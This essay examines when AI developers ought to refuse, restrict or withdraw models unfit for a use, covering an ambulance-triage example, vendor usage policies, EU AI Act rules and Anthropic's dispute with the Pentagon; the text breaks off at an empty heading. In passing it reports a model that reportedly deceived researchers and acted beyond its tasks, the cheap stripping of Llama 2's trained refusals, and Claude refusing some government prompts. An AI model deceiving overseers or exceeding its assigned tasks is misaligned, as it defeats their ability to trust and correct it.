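Parnas, who had no general objection to weapons, left because he thought the system could not work. For a long time, writers on AI ethics gave this kind of objection much less attention than bias or privacy. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues criticised researchers, journalists and policymakers for assuming that AI systems worked and then asking whether they were fair. They argued that many systems on sale did not work, and that people should first ask whether a system works. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks,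 engineering mistakes, failures that appear after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do.

Sharma makes a similar argument about the pandemic. In 2020 companies and researchers produced hundreds of AI tools to help diagnose Covid-19 or care for patients, and built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Later studies concluded that none of the tools they examined was ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma blames bad data and weak methods, but also the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate customers. An ambulance service with too few dispatchers may be desperate too, and so more willing to believe that a model works.

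AI models have become far more capable since 2022, and many now do difficult work well. Whether a model is fit for a particular use still matters, but it has become harder to judge. A demonstration would expose a model that failed at everything, but one that handles more than 99% of emergency calls correctly may go into service long before anyone notices which calls it gets wrong.

### Three views of what the developer owes

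One view is that once the service knows about the missed strokes, the decision belongs to the service and the developer should respect it. The service knows how long callers wait, how many dispatchers it can hire and what else it could do with the money. It makes such trade-offs every day and answers to the public for them in a way that the developer does not. A developer that refuses to sell replaces the service's judgment about acceptable risk with its own, though it knows much less about the local alternatives.

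Another view is that the developer owes candour and is otherwise free to sell or refuse. This duty is demanding, because the developer would have to volunteer its worst results, correct the service's misunderstandings and say plainly that it thinks the project will fail. But it would not have to predict what happens in a dispatch room it has never seen. Outsiders can also check candour fairly easily by comparing what the developer told the service with its test records.

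The third view is that the developer must refuse if grave harm would fall on people who have not agreed to the risk. Suppose a mechanic tells a bus owner that the brakes are failing, and the owner asks for the keys back because passengers are waiting. The mechanic has been honest, but the owner has no right to accept the risk on the passengers' behalf. Callers to an ambulance service are in a similar position, and § 389 reflects the same idea by keeping a supplier liable to people who did not know of the danger.

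This last view needs a limit, because almost everything an ambulance service does puts someone at risk without their consent. Even a new telephone system may drop a call. A duty to refuse makes sense only if the risk is worse than what callers would otherwise face, or if it falls unfairly on some of them.

### Whether another company would sell it anyway

Refusing achieves little if the service simply buys from someone else. Suppose further tests show that the developer's model would miss 840 emergencies a year, compared with 800 for the dispatchers alone, while a rival's model would miss 1,200. If the developer refuses, let *q* be the chance that the service buys the rival's model instead of keeping its dispatchers. The expected number of misses is then

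1,200*q* + 800(1 − *q*) = 800 + 400*q*.

This is more than 840 whenever *q* is above 10%. So even a fairly small chance that the service will buy the worse model can make refusal more dangerous than selling.

The calculation depends heavily on *q*, which the developer has to estimate and has a financial reason to overestimate. A refusal can also lower *q* if the developer explains it, because an ambulance service that learns why one company won't sell its model for triage may ask the rival for the same tests. Parnas expected the Pentagon to find experts who disagreed with him, and it did, but his resignation led to a public debate. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported his December 1985 testimony to a congressional committee that the software could not be trusted.

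Some philosophers deny that a refusal should be judged only by its results. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who can take a job in a weapons laboratory and knows that a more zealous chemist will get it if he declines. Williams thought George could still have good reason to decline, because what he himself does matters as well as what happens. This argument is persuasive when the work itself is objectionable, but less so when the only objection to a sale is that people will be hurt, since a refusal that leads to more missed emergencies defeats its own purpose.

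Refusal would achieve more if all developers refused together, but that is difficult to organise. Some academics urged their colleagues not to take funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared their concern about the programme's goals but thought that such pressure damaged universities. In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Siekevitz answered that the funding was itself political and that scientists were free to resist it and to tell others so. Companies that refuse together also have to consider competition law. NSPE's code prohibited competitive bidding until a court ordered the society to drop the rule. A licence like the one Sharma proposes would avoid much of this difficulty, because if an engineer refused, any replacement would have the same duties.

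### When refusal would leave people worse off

Sharma accepts that failing to use AI where it helps also harms the public. She mentions an AI system, approved for Britain's National Health Service, that diagnoses eight common mental disorders with 93% accuracy and could help patients get care sooner.

Suppose the ambulance model would cut missed emergencies from 800 a year to 400 but raise missed strokes from 100 to 150. If the developer refuses, 400 more emergencies a year go unrecognised. Most callers do not know in advance what kind of emergency they will have, so if asked then, they would probably choose the service with the model because it gives them a better chance overall. None of them has consented, but the sale is much easier to justify to them than it would be if the model made everyone less safe.

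That justification does not work for people who can predict that they will do worse. Someone who has already had a stroke may well prefer the old dispatchers, and so may a Nepali speaker if the model handles Nepali calls badly. Under the ACM code, members should give priority to less advantaged groups when interests conflict, which suggests that the developer should not judge the model only by its total number of misses. The developer could often protect these groups without refusing, for example by keeping the model off Nepali calls and requiring dispatchers to ask every caller about signs of a stroke.

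These figures also use the service's present staffing as the comparison, which is wrong if the service can afford more dispatchers and wants the model only to save on salaries.

### Whether to trust the developer's judgment

The developer may be wrong about whether its model is unfit for a use. Parnas and Seitz, both accomplished computer scientists, saw the same proposals and reached opposite conclusions. An AI developer has good evidence about its model's errors but often poor evidence about how dispatchers will respond to them. If developers had a duty to refuse whenever they had doubts, many people would lose useful tools, mostly because of guesses.

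Developers also stand to gain whether they sell or refuse. A sale brings in money, while a refusal protects the developer from lawsuits and bad publicity but leaves callers it will never hear about worse off. Parnas gave up well-paid work and expected to lose all his military contracts, though in the end he did not. That does not make him right, but it is a reason to believe he meant what he said. A company that turns down a small customer and avoids a large liability gives much weaker evidence of sincerity.

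The service's judgment is not neutral either. Its managers may gain from lower costs or shorter queues, while the risk would probably fall on stroke patients. If both parties are biased, the best remedy is probably to have outsiders review the evidence. The developer could give its reasons in writing and invite independent clinicians to check them. If they found the model safe enough, the developer should reconsider its refusal.

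### Whether selling makes the developer complicit

A developer that knows its model will miss some callers' strokes, and sells it to a service anyway, contributes to the harm those callers suffer. Warning the service does not change this, because the developer still supplies the model and knows the likely result. This is the most serious objection to the view that developers need only be candid about their models' flaws.

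But complicity usually means helping someone else do wrong. If the service has compared the model with its alternatives and reasonably concluded that the model will save lives, it wrongs no one by buying it, so the developer has no wrong to share in. The developer would be helping the service endanger callers to save money, however, if the service intends to replace competent dispatchers and send low-rated calls to the nurse line unchecked. The charge of complicity therefore depends, like the argument about withheld benefits, on how callers would fare without the model.

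A developer's responsibility also depends on how much it contributes to the use. A company that knows nothing about the use has done very little it could be blamed for, while one whose engineers set the threshold for the nurse line has helped decide which callers wait. A developer that hosts its model keeps contributing after the sale, because it takes part in every call.

### When the duty to refuse is strongest

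The case for letting the buyer decide is strong when the buyer bears the harm, as when a company uses a model to check its own accounts. It is much weaker when the harm falls on people who cannot avoid the system and may not know it exists. Even then, it is usually enough for the developer to be candid with the buyer about the model's limits, provided the buyer can act on that information and intends to.

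The moral case for refusing is strongest when the developer has specific evidence that its model would cause deaths or other grave harm to people who have not agreed to the risk, and when a realistic alternative would be safer for them. It must also be true that no restriction or warning would protect them, or that the service has rejected every one that would. The duty is also stronger if the developer would be helping to run the system, or if no rival could easily take the developer's place.

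An ambulance service that wants to dismiss trained dispatchers and leave the model's ratings unchecked meets all the main conditions, so the developer should refuse even if the contract is large and legal. A service whose callers wait ten minutes for an answer may not meet them, and the developer could be right to supply it with a restricted version. In many real cases, nobody will yet know which description is closer. The developer should then keep the model off live calls until someone finds out, and help with a silent trial in the meantime.

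## Declining, restricting or withdrawing

A developer that decides its model should stay off live emergency calls can act on that decision in several ways. Saying so in the documentation takes little effort, but a busy ambulance service can ignore it. The developer can also switch the model off, which works immediately but may leave callers waiting longer for an answer if dispatchers already depend on it. Between these extremes, it can ban the use by contract, require human review, vet its customers, build technical blocks, open access in stages or refuse to sell.

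### Rules that depend on the customer

Stating limits only in documentation is the weakest measure, especially when the limits are general. OpenAI advises people to keep a human involved when they use ChatGPT for important work, because it can be inaccurate. This is sensible, but an ambulance service could not learn from it which calls to worry about. The developer also cannot enforce advice, because a customer who ignores it breaks no rule.

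A usage policy makes the limit a contract term, so the developer can cut off a customer that breaks it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) do this for models that control robots. Google has not tested these models with every make of robot, so customers must agree not to use them for safety-critical work in settings such as health care and transport. Such a ban takes little effort to write, and it mostly burdens customers who could have used the model safely.

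The developer then has to find the customers who break the ban. Google stores prompts from its paid service for a limited time to look for breaches, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It can ban an account for breaking any of its terms, so the figure is poor evidence of how often it would catch a hospital using its model, Claude, for a forbidden task. A full transcript of an emergency call is easy to recognise, but a request with only an age and a list of symptoms looks like thousands of permitted ones. A developer that sells through a cloud company may not see the prompts at all.

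Requiring human review adds to the customer's costs. In the earlier example, the model would rate about 200,000 of the ambulance service's calls a year as less urgent. Spending one extra minute on each would take about 3,300 hours, roughly two full-time jobs. A service of this size can afford that, but it removes some of the saving that made the model attractive, so managers will be tempted to hurry the reviewers.

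The developer cannot detect this from its own logs, which contain the model's ratings but not what dispatchers did next. It could require the service to report how often dispatchers overrule the model. If they almost never do, either the model is excellent or dispatchers aren't really checking its ratings. The service can find out which by slipping recorded calls with ratings known to be wrong into training sessions.

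### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules of the three. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, lists "setting triage or waitlist priority" as a high-risk use, which plainly covers the ambulance model. A person with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review each recommendation, and be free to change it, before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that it used AI. Seattle's fire department did not tell callers about Corti's software, and a service that did the same with Claude would break Anthropic's rules. In 2025, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing uses, so a tool that only dispatchers saw might have been exempt.

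Anthropic does not require review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as granting a public service. A model that only moves calls up the queue probably does not qualify, because when crews are short, every call that moves up pushes another one down.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions that materially affect matters such as a person's safety or access to essential services without human review. The rule does not specify the reviewer's qualifications. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in fields such as health care, unless a human supervises. One person could arguably supervise hundreds of decisions at once, a much looser check than reviewing each one. But the terms for Google's Gemini API, the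 service through which software companies use its models, are much stricter about medicine.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in high-stakes decisions | A qualified person reviews each recommendation | Human review | Human supervision |
| Must the customer tell the person affected? | Yes | Not under this rule | Not under this rule |
| Medical uses | Allowed with review and disclosure | Allowed with review; tailored advice that requires a licence needs a licensed professional | Gemini API terms ban clinical practice and medical advice |
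| Approval in advance | For adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and life sciences | For police, intelligence and national security uses | Google may review applications with looser safety settings |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or requires customers to test the model on their own cases. An ambulance service could therefore comply with Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy while using a model that nobody had tested on its calls. Google's medical ban avoids this problem, but it applies equally to a model that misses half of all strokes and to one that misses none. The ban probably has more to do with medical device law than with test results.

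### Vetting, blocks and stages

Developers used to vet customers more. OpenAI once required companies to submit their applications for review before launch. According to its changelog, in October 2022 it let them launch without waiting for approval, and in November it dropped registration and began to rely on monitoring. It still requires approval for a few kinds of use. Vetting everyone became impractical as the number of customers grew, because someone has to read every application. But a developer could still vet the small share of customers who want to use a model where lives are at stake.

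Vetting for fitness also requires different questions from vetting for misuse. Anthropic's verification programmes let customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. The main worry in those fields is a customer with bad intentions, so it helps a lot to know who the customer is. An ambulance service clearly means well, but the developer still needs to know who rechecks the low-rated calls and whether the service records what happened to those callers. These practices can change after approval, for instance if a new manager drops the second check to save money, so approval should expire.

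Technical blocks work even if the customer never reads the contract. The developer could train the model to refuse emergency triage, or run a filter that stops such requests. But the filter would also block requests from a college that uses invented calls to train dispatchers, and a determined customer could reword its requests until they got through. Anthropic accepts that users can be blocked without having broken a rule.

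For a known customer, the developer can block a use more precisely by limiting the answers the model may give. The ambulance service's version could return either "send an ambulance now" or no rating. This limit would be hard to evade, but dispatchers may learn to read a missing rating as reassurance, which would bring back the error the limit was supposed to prevent.

Staged access limits how many people an unknown flaw can hurt. Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions required a doctor's approval at first and lighter checks later. Developers can do something similar by contract. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use unfinished products only for evaluation and testing, though Google exempts some preview models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on its platform for business customers. Staged access tends to fail through exemptions like these, because a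 customer who builds something useful during the trial wants to keep it and the developer wants the revenue. The number of calls is at least easy to monitor, since a customer who agreed to a test of 500 calls and sends 500 a day has obviously gone live.

### Refusing to sell

In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, declined to put face recognition on its cameras for the time being, but continued its research. Its ethics board had concluded that the technology was not reliable enough, and wanted it to be far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and genders, before anyone used it on body cameras. The board also thought that no police force should adopt it without open public debate, an objection that greater accuracy would not resolve.

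In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon cameras with about 50 officers and a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had chaired Axon's ethics board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside scrutiny. It was reasonable for Axon to reconsider after six years of technical progress. But the 2019 refusal included no number for "far more accurate", so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging whether the cameras were ready.

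OpenAI declined to release an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, according to which the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. It was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous when nobody is watching it.

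No customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could shelve it without a transition plan. The main losses were revenue for OpenAI and, for customers, a model they would have used for harmless work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so a refusal to release can be short if the developer knows what it has to fix.

A refusal to sell fails when the customer can buy the product from someone else, as several drug makers discovered when they barred sales for executions. In 2016 Pfizer limited seven of its drugs to distributors that agreed not to resell them to prisons for that purpose. It objected to this use on moral grounds, saying it made its products to save lives.

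In July 2018 Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier with drugs that included midazolam, a sedative made by Alvogen. Alvogen sued, alleging that the state had bought the drug through a distributor, Cardinal Health, and hidden what it was for, although Alvogen had already told Nevada officials that it objected. A state judge stopped the execution hours before it was due. In September she barred Nevada from using Alvogen's midazolam while the case continued, because she thought Alvogen had a reasonable chance of winning. Dozier died by suicide in January 2019, and the case never produced a final judgment on Alvogen's claims.

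The distributor McKesson had been less successful in Arkansas in April 2017. It said the state had bought a paralysing drug without revealing that the drug was for executions. A trial judge blocked the drug's use, but the state's supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men that month. These cases give a supplier some hope, but not much confidence, of enforcing a refusal against a customer that evades it by deception. An AI developer should at least bind its resellers to the same refusal. If it hosts the model, it can also cut off a customer's access without going to court.

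### Withdrawing a model already in use

In January 2023 OpenAI released a free tool for detecting text written by AI. In OpenAI's tests, the tool correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose a university ran it on 1,000 essays, including 100 written by AI. At those rates it would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so about three in four of the accused students would be innocent.

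OpenAI had published these rates and warned people not to base decisions mainly on the tool. It still withdrew the tool that July, citing its low accuracy. Nobody's safety depended on the detector, so OpenAI could remove it without advance notice.

Withdrawing the ambulance model would be much harder. The developer can switch it off the same day if the service still has enough trained dispatchers. But if the service has let half of them go, a sudden shutdown might cause more deaths than the missed strokes. In that case, the developer should immediately require a second check on low-rated calls, take on no new customers for this use, and set an end date that gives the service time to hire. If the fault came with an update, the developer may also be able to return the service to an earlier version, as long as somebody tested that version on the same kind of calls.

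Once a developer switches off a hosted model, it no longer has to detect unfit uses of it. The developer is more likely to fail by waiting too long, because withdrawal can involve refunds, claims for breach of contract and an admission that something was wrong.

### Released weights

Almost none of these measures work if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer doesn't receive their prompts, so it cannot detect forbidden uses, and it cannot cut off their access. Existing copies still work even if the developer takes down the download page.

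A developer that has released its model's weights can still state limits and attach a licence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers its models for builders of health software, bans misleading claims about a model's capability in health. But Google would normally learn of a breach only if someone reported it. Refusals trained into the model are also weak protection. In 2023 researchers removed most of them from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

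Released weights have one advantage for fitness. The ambulance service could keep the exact version it had tested, so no update could suddenly change the error rate. But release is the developer's last real chance to decline, and the developer must decide for every future user at once, before knowing who they are. The most useful thing it can add to the weights is a label listing the tasks the model has failed.

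### The European rules

The EU's AI Act assigns responsibility according to a system's intended purpose, which its provider sets through instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. For example, an ambulance service that bought a general office assistant from a developer and turned it into a system for sorting emergency calls would have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, risk management and documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns companies to anticipate such changes, since a system can become high-risk well after its sale.

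The developer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the service comply. Under amendments from July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, targeted access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A developer that knew about the missed strokes would therefore have to disclose them.

The duty to help does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms could therefore relieve the developer of the duty to disclose what its tests found. This exception makes sense if the developer enforces the ban, because the service should not have been using the system for triage. It makes much less sense if the developer keeps taking the service's money without enforcing the ban. A separate paragraph does require a company that supplies a model for a high-risk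 system to agree in writing with its customer on the information the customer needs. Developers that release general-purpose models under open-source licences are not exempt from this requirement.

Under *Article 20* of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform those who use it. If the system endangers health or safety, the provider must also investigate and notify the authorities. In the example, these duties fall on the ambulance service because it became the provider. It may be unable to correct a model it does not control, in which case it can only stop using it.

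These rules are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include emergency calls, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

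It also confirms a generous grace period. A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The Act as first passed required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 at the latest. A significant design change ends the grace period, so a company that redesigned its triage system to catch more strokes could face a full assessment that it would avoid by leaving the fault unfixed.

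A new EU rule comes closer to a duty to refuse. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that foreseeably and repeatedly produces sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. The rule addresses a wrongful use, but legislators could write a similar one for uses a model is unfit for, with an error limit in place of the filters.

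### What a defensible refusal contains

If the developer declines the ambulance sale, it should be able to put its reasons on one page:

- **The use it declines.** It will not supply this version of the model for sorting live emergency calls where a low rating can delay an ambulance. Other medical work is not affected.
- **The evidence.** The model missed two of 1,500 calls that needed an ambulance. The true rate could be as high as 0.42%, about twice the service's limit, and both missed calls were strokes.
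- **The result that would change the answer.** The developer will reconsider if the model misses no more than 12 of 10,000 local calls that needed an ambulance, and none of 300 strokes. The second result would put the miss rate for strokes below about 1%, if the service's clinicians accept that figure.
- **An alternative.** The service can use the model for transcription now, and the developer will help with a silent trial on live calls.
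- **A transition plan.** If a pilot is already running, dispatchers recheck every low-rated call until a fixed end date.

The service can dispute each of these points. For example, if it shows that its dispatchers miss more strokes than the model does, the developer should change its mind.

A refusal is overbroad when it covers uses that the evidence doesn't show to be unsafe. If one version of a model has missed two strokes, the developer has a reason to keep that version off emergency lines, but not to refuse a hospital that wants help with appointment letters. Developers often prefer the broader ban because it is easier to write and to defend in public, but it leaves the hospital without that help.

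A refusal is pretextual when the developer cites safety but is acting for another reason, such as protecting its own product. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), Kodak had refused to sell photocopier parts to independent repair firms, and said this was partly to protect the quality of service. The US Supreme Court found grounds to doubt this explanation, including that Kodak sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines. Similarly, an AI developer would invite suspicion if it refused a rival's triage company on safety grounds but supplied the same model to an ambulance service with weaker checks. It would also invite suspicion if it produced no test results, or raised a new objection each time the customer answered the last one.

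A developer may also present a moral objection as a technical one, because unreliability is easier to discuss with a customer than wrongdoing. When Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs for lethal injections, it did not claim that the drugs would be ineffective. A developer that would refuse a use even with a perfect model should say so at the start. Otherwise, the customer may spend months fixing a fault that was not the reason for the refusal.

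## When the customer insists: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer that disagrees with a developer's refusal can usually only look for another supplier, but a government can also punish the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, giving a mainly technical reason for one and a mainly political reason for the other. The Pentagon excluded the company as a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different statutes. One court ruled for Anthropic and the other ruled against it.

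### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers, and by January 2026 their terms allowed even offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

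In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services.

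Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the company's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it wanted a different supplier.

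Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal notices under two statutes followed, dated 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close".

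### A technical objection and a political one

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on the grounds that Claude was unfit for them. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. This objection would no longer apply if a later model made almost no mistakes, though other people would still object to machines deciding whom to kill.

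Anthropic's main objection to surveillance would apply even if its model worked perfectly. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more capable model would make that problem worse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic also raised a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

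Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's failures mainly strengthens its objection to autonomous weapons. The company blurred the difference between this and its other objection by also arguing that giving up its restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values". This made it easier for Hegseth to dismiss both objections as ideology. The objection to autonomous weapons would probably have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it separately and included test results.

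### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, because voters elected them and not Anthropic. The law also limits what the armed forces may do, and officers answer for breaking it. If one supplier can forbid a lawful use of force, so can the companies that supply satellite links or maps, and a military operation might then need the approval of several companies. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

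The Pentagon also feared that the restrictions could hinder it in an emergency. Commanders at a base under attack by a swarm of drones would have no time to interpret a contract. According to a court declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did not block anything in either case, but a commander could reasonably prefer a supplier who never questions how the military uses its product.

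Some restrictions are in the model itself, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles that can make it refuse requests. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lawfare describes the government's wider concern as undisclosed guardrails that reflect a company's private view of morality.

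Finally, the military has its own process for deciding whether a weapon works. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for realistic testing. Most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. These reviewers know the weapon, the enemy and the rules of engagement, most of which the developer of a general-purpose model will never see.

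This is a good argument against a developer that wants the final say on weapons, but a weaker one against a developer that reports what it knows. The reviewers can judge a weapon properly only if someone tells them how its model fails. The directive is also Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it, and they can waive the senior review in urgent cases. It gives outsiders no power to stop a weapon the reviewers have approved.

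### Anthropic's replies

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the one its executive had asked about. The two restrictions had been in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and praised its work.

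Anthropic also had no means of enforcing its restrictions. It cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude Gov, and once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets, the company might never have found out, and could have done little except complain that the contract had been broken. "Veto" is therefore a strong word for what Anthropic had. But the restrictions still mattered, because a military that intends to honor its contracts has to plan around the limits in them.

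Several independent commentators thought the Pentagon had overreacted. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, contrasts the Pentagon's choice of a rarely used statute with the ordinary ways of winding down a contract. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, calls the label "plain old bullying". In the D.C. Circuit, one outside brief supported the Pentagon and fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from retired senior officers and former service secretaries.

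Most of this criticism is about the punishment, and it does not show that the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's terms. A government can reasonably want full control of its tools and buy them from a company that will give it that control.

### The evidence that Claude was unfit

The public record contains little evidence on whether Claude could do the job. The Northern District's order explains that language models can act against their developers' intentions or reflect mistakes in their training data, and that these risks grow when nobody supervises the models. It mentions no error rate for identifying targets and no result that would have led Anthropic to lift the restriction.

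Anthropic may have shown the Pentagon more evidence in private, and there are good reasons not to publish a list of ways to confuse a military model. Still, outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that its models are unfit for the uses it refused. The refusal covered narrow uses, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. But a defensible refusal also includes the evidence and a test that would change the answer, and Anthropic made neither public.

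The Pentagon did not publish evidence that Claude was fit either. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

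That testing weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could secretly sabotage a model, but it supports the claim that the Pentagon can judge fitness for itself. But good results on intelligence reports would not show that a model can tell a soldier from a farmer. As with emergency calls, ruling out very rare errors would take tens of thousands of realistic trials. David Parnas's objection to the missile shield also applies, because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody tested.

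### What rival developers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The contract wording that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it had still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. For this it relied on existing law and Pentagon policy cited in the contract, and on running the models in the cloud under its own safety systems. After criticism, it added wording on the surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard a few days before OpenAI's deal.

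In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so about a competitor. If a contract allows whatever law and policy allow, the government sets the limit and can move it, so OpenAI's wording commits it to less than Anthropic's did. But a developer that runs its own safety systems may be able to stop a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore be stricter in practice, though outsiders cannot check.

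Anthropic's refusal therefore did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. Whether it made anyone safer depends on how well the rivals' models perform in the same role and how the Pentagon uses them, and neither is public. The refusal did start a public argument about autonomous weapons, much as Parnas's resignation did about missile defence.

### The ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. One of Hegseth's two designations relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the definition refers to covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

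The government's reasons had also changed during the case. Michael had warned in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin pointed out that many software vendors could try something similar.

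She found serious faults in the procedure too. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, and the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. Michael's memo had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, which had treated Anthropic as essential to national security only days before Hegseth called it a danger.

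She ruled against the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The government admitted it had no statutory basis for that order. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The ruling for the Pentagon

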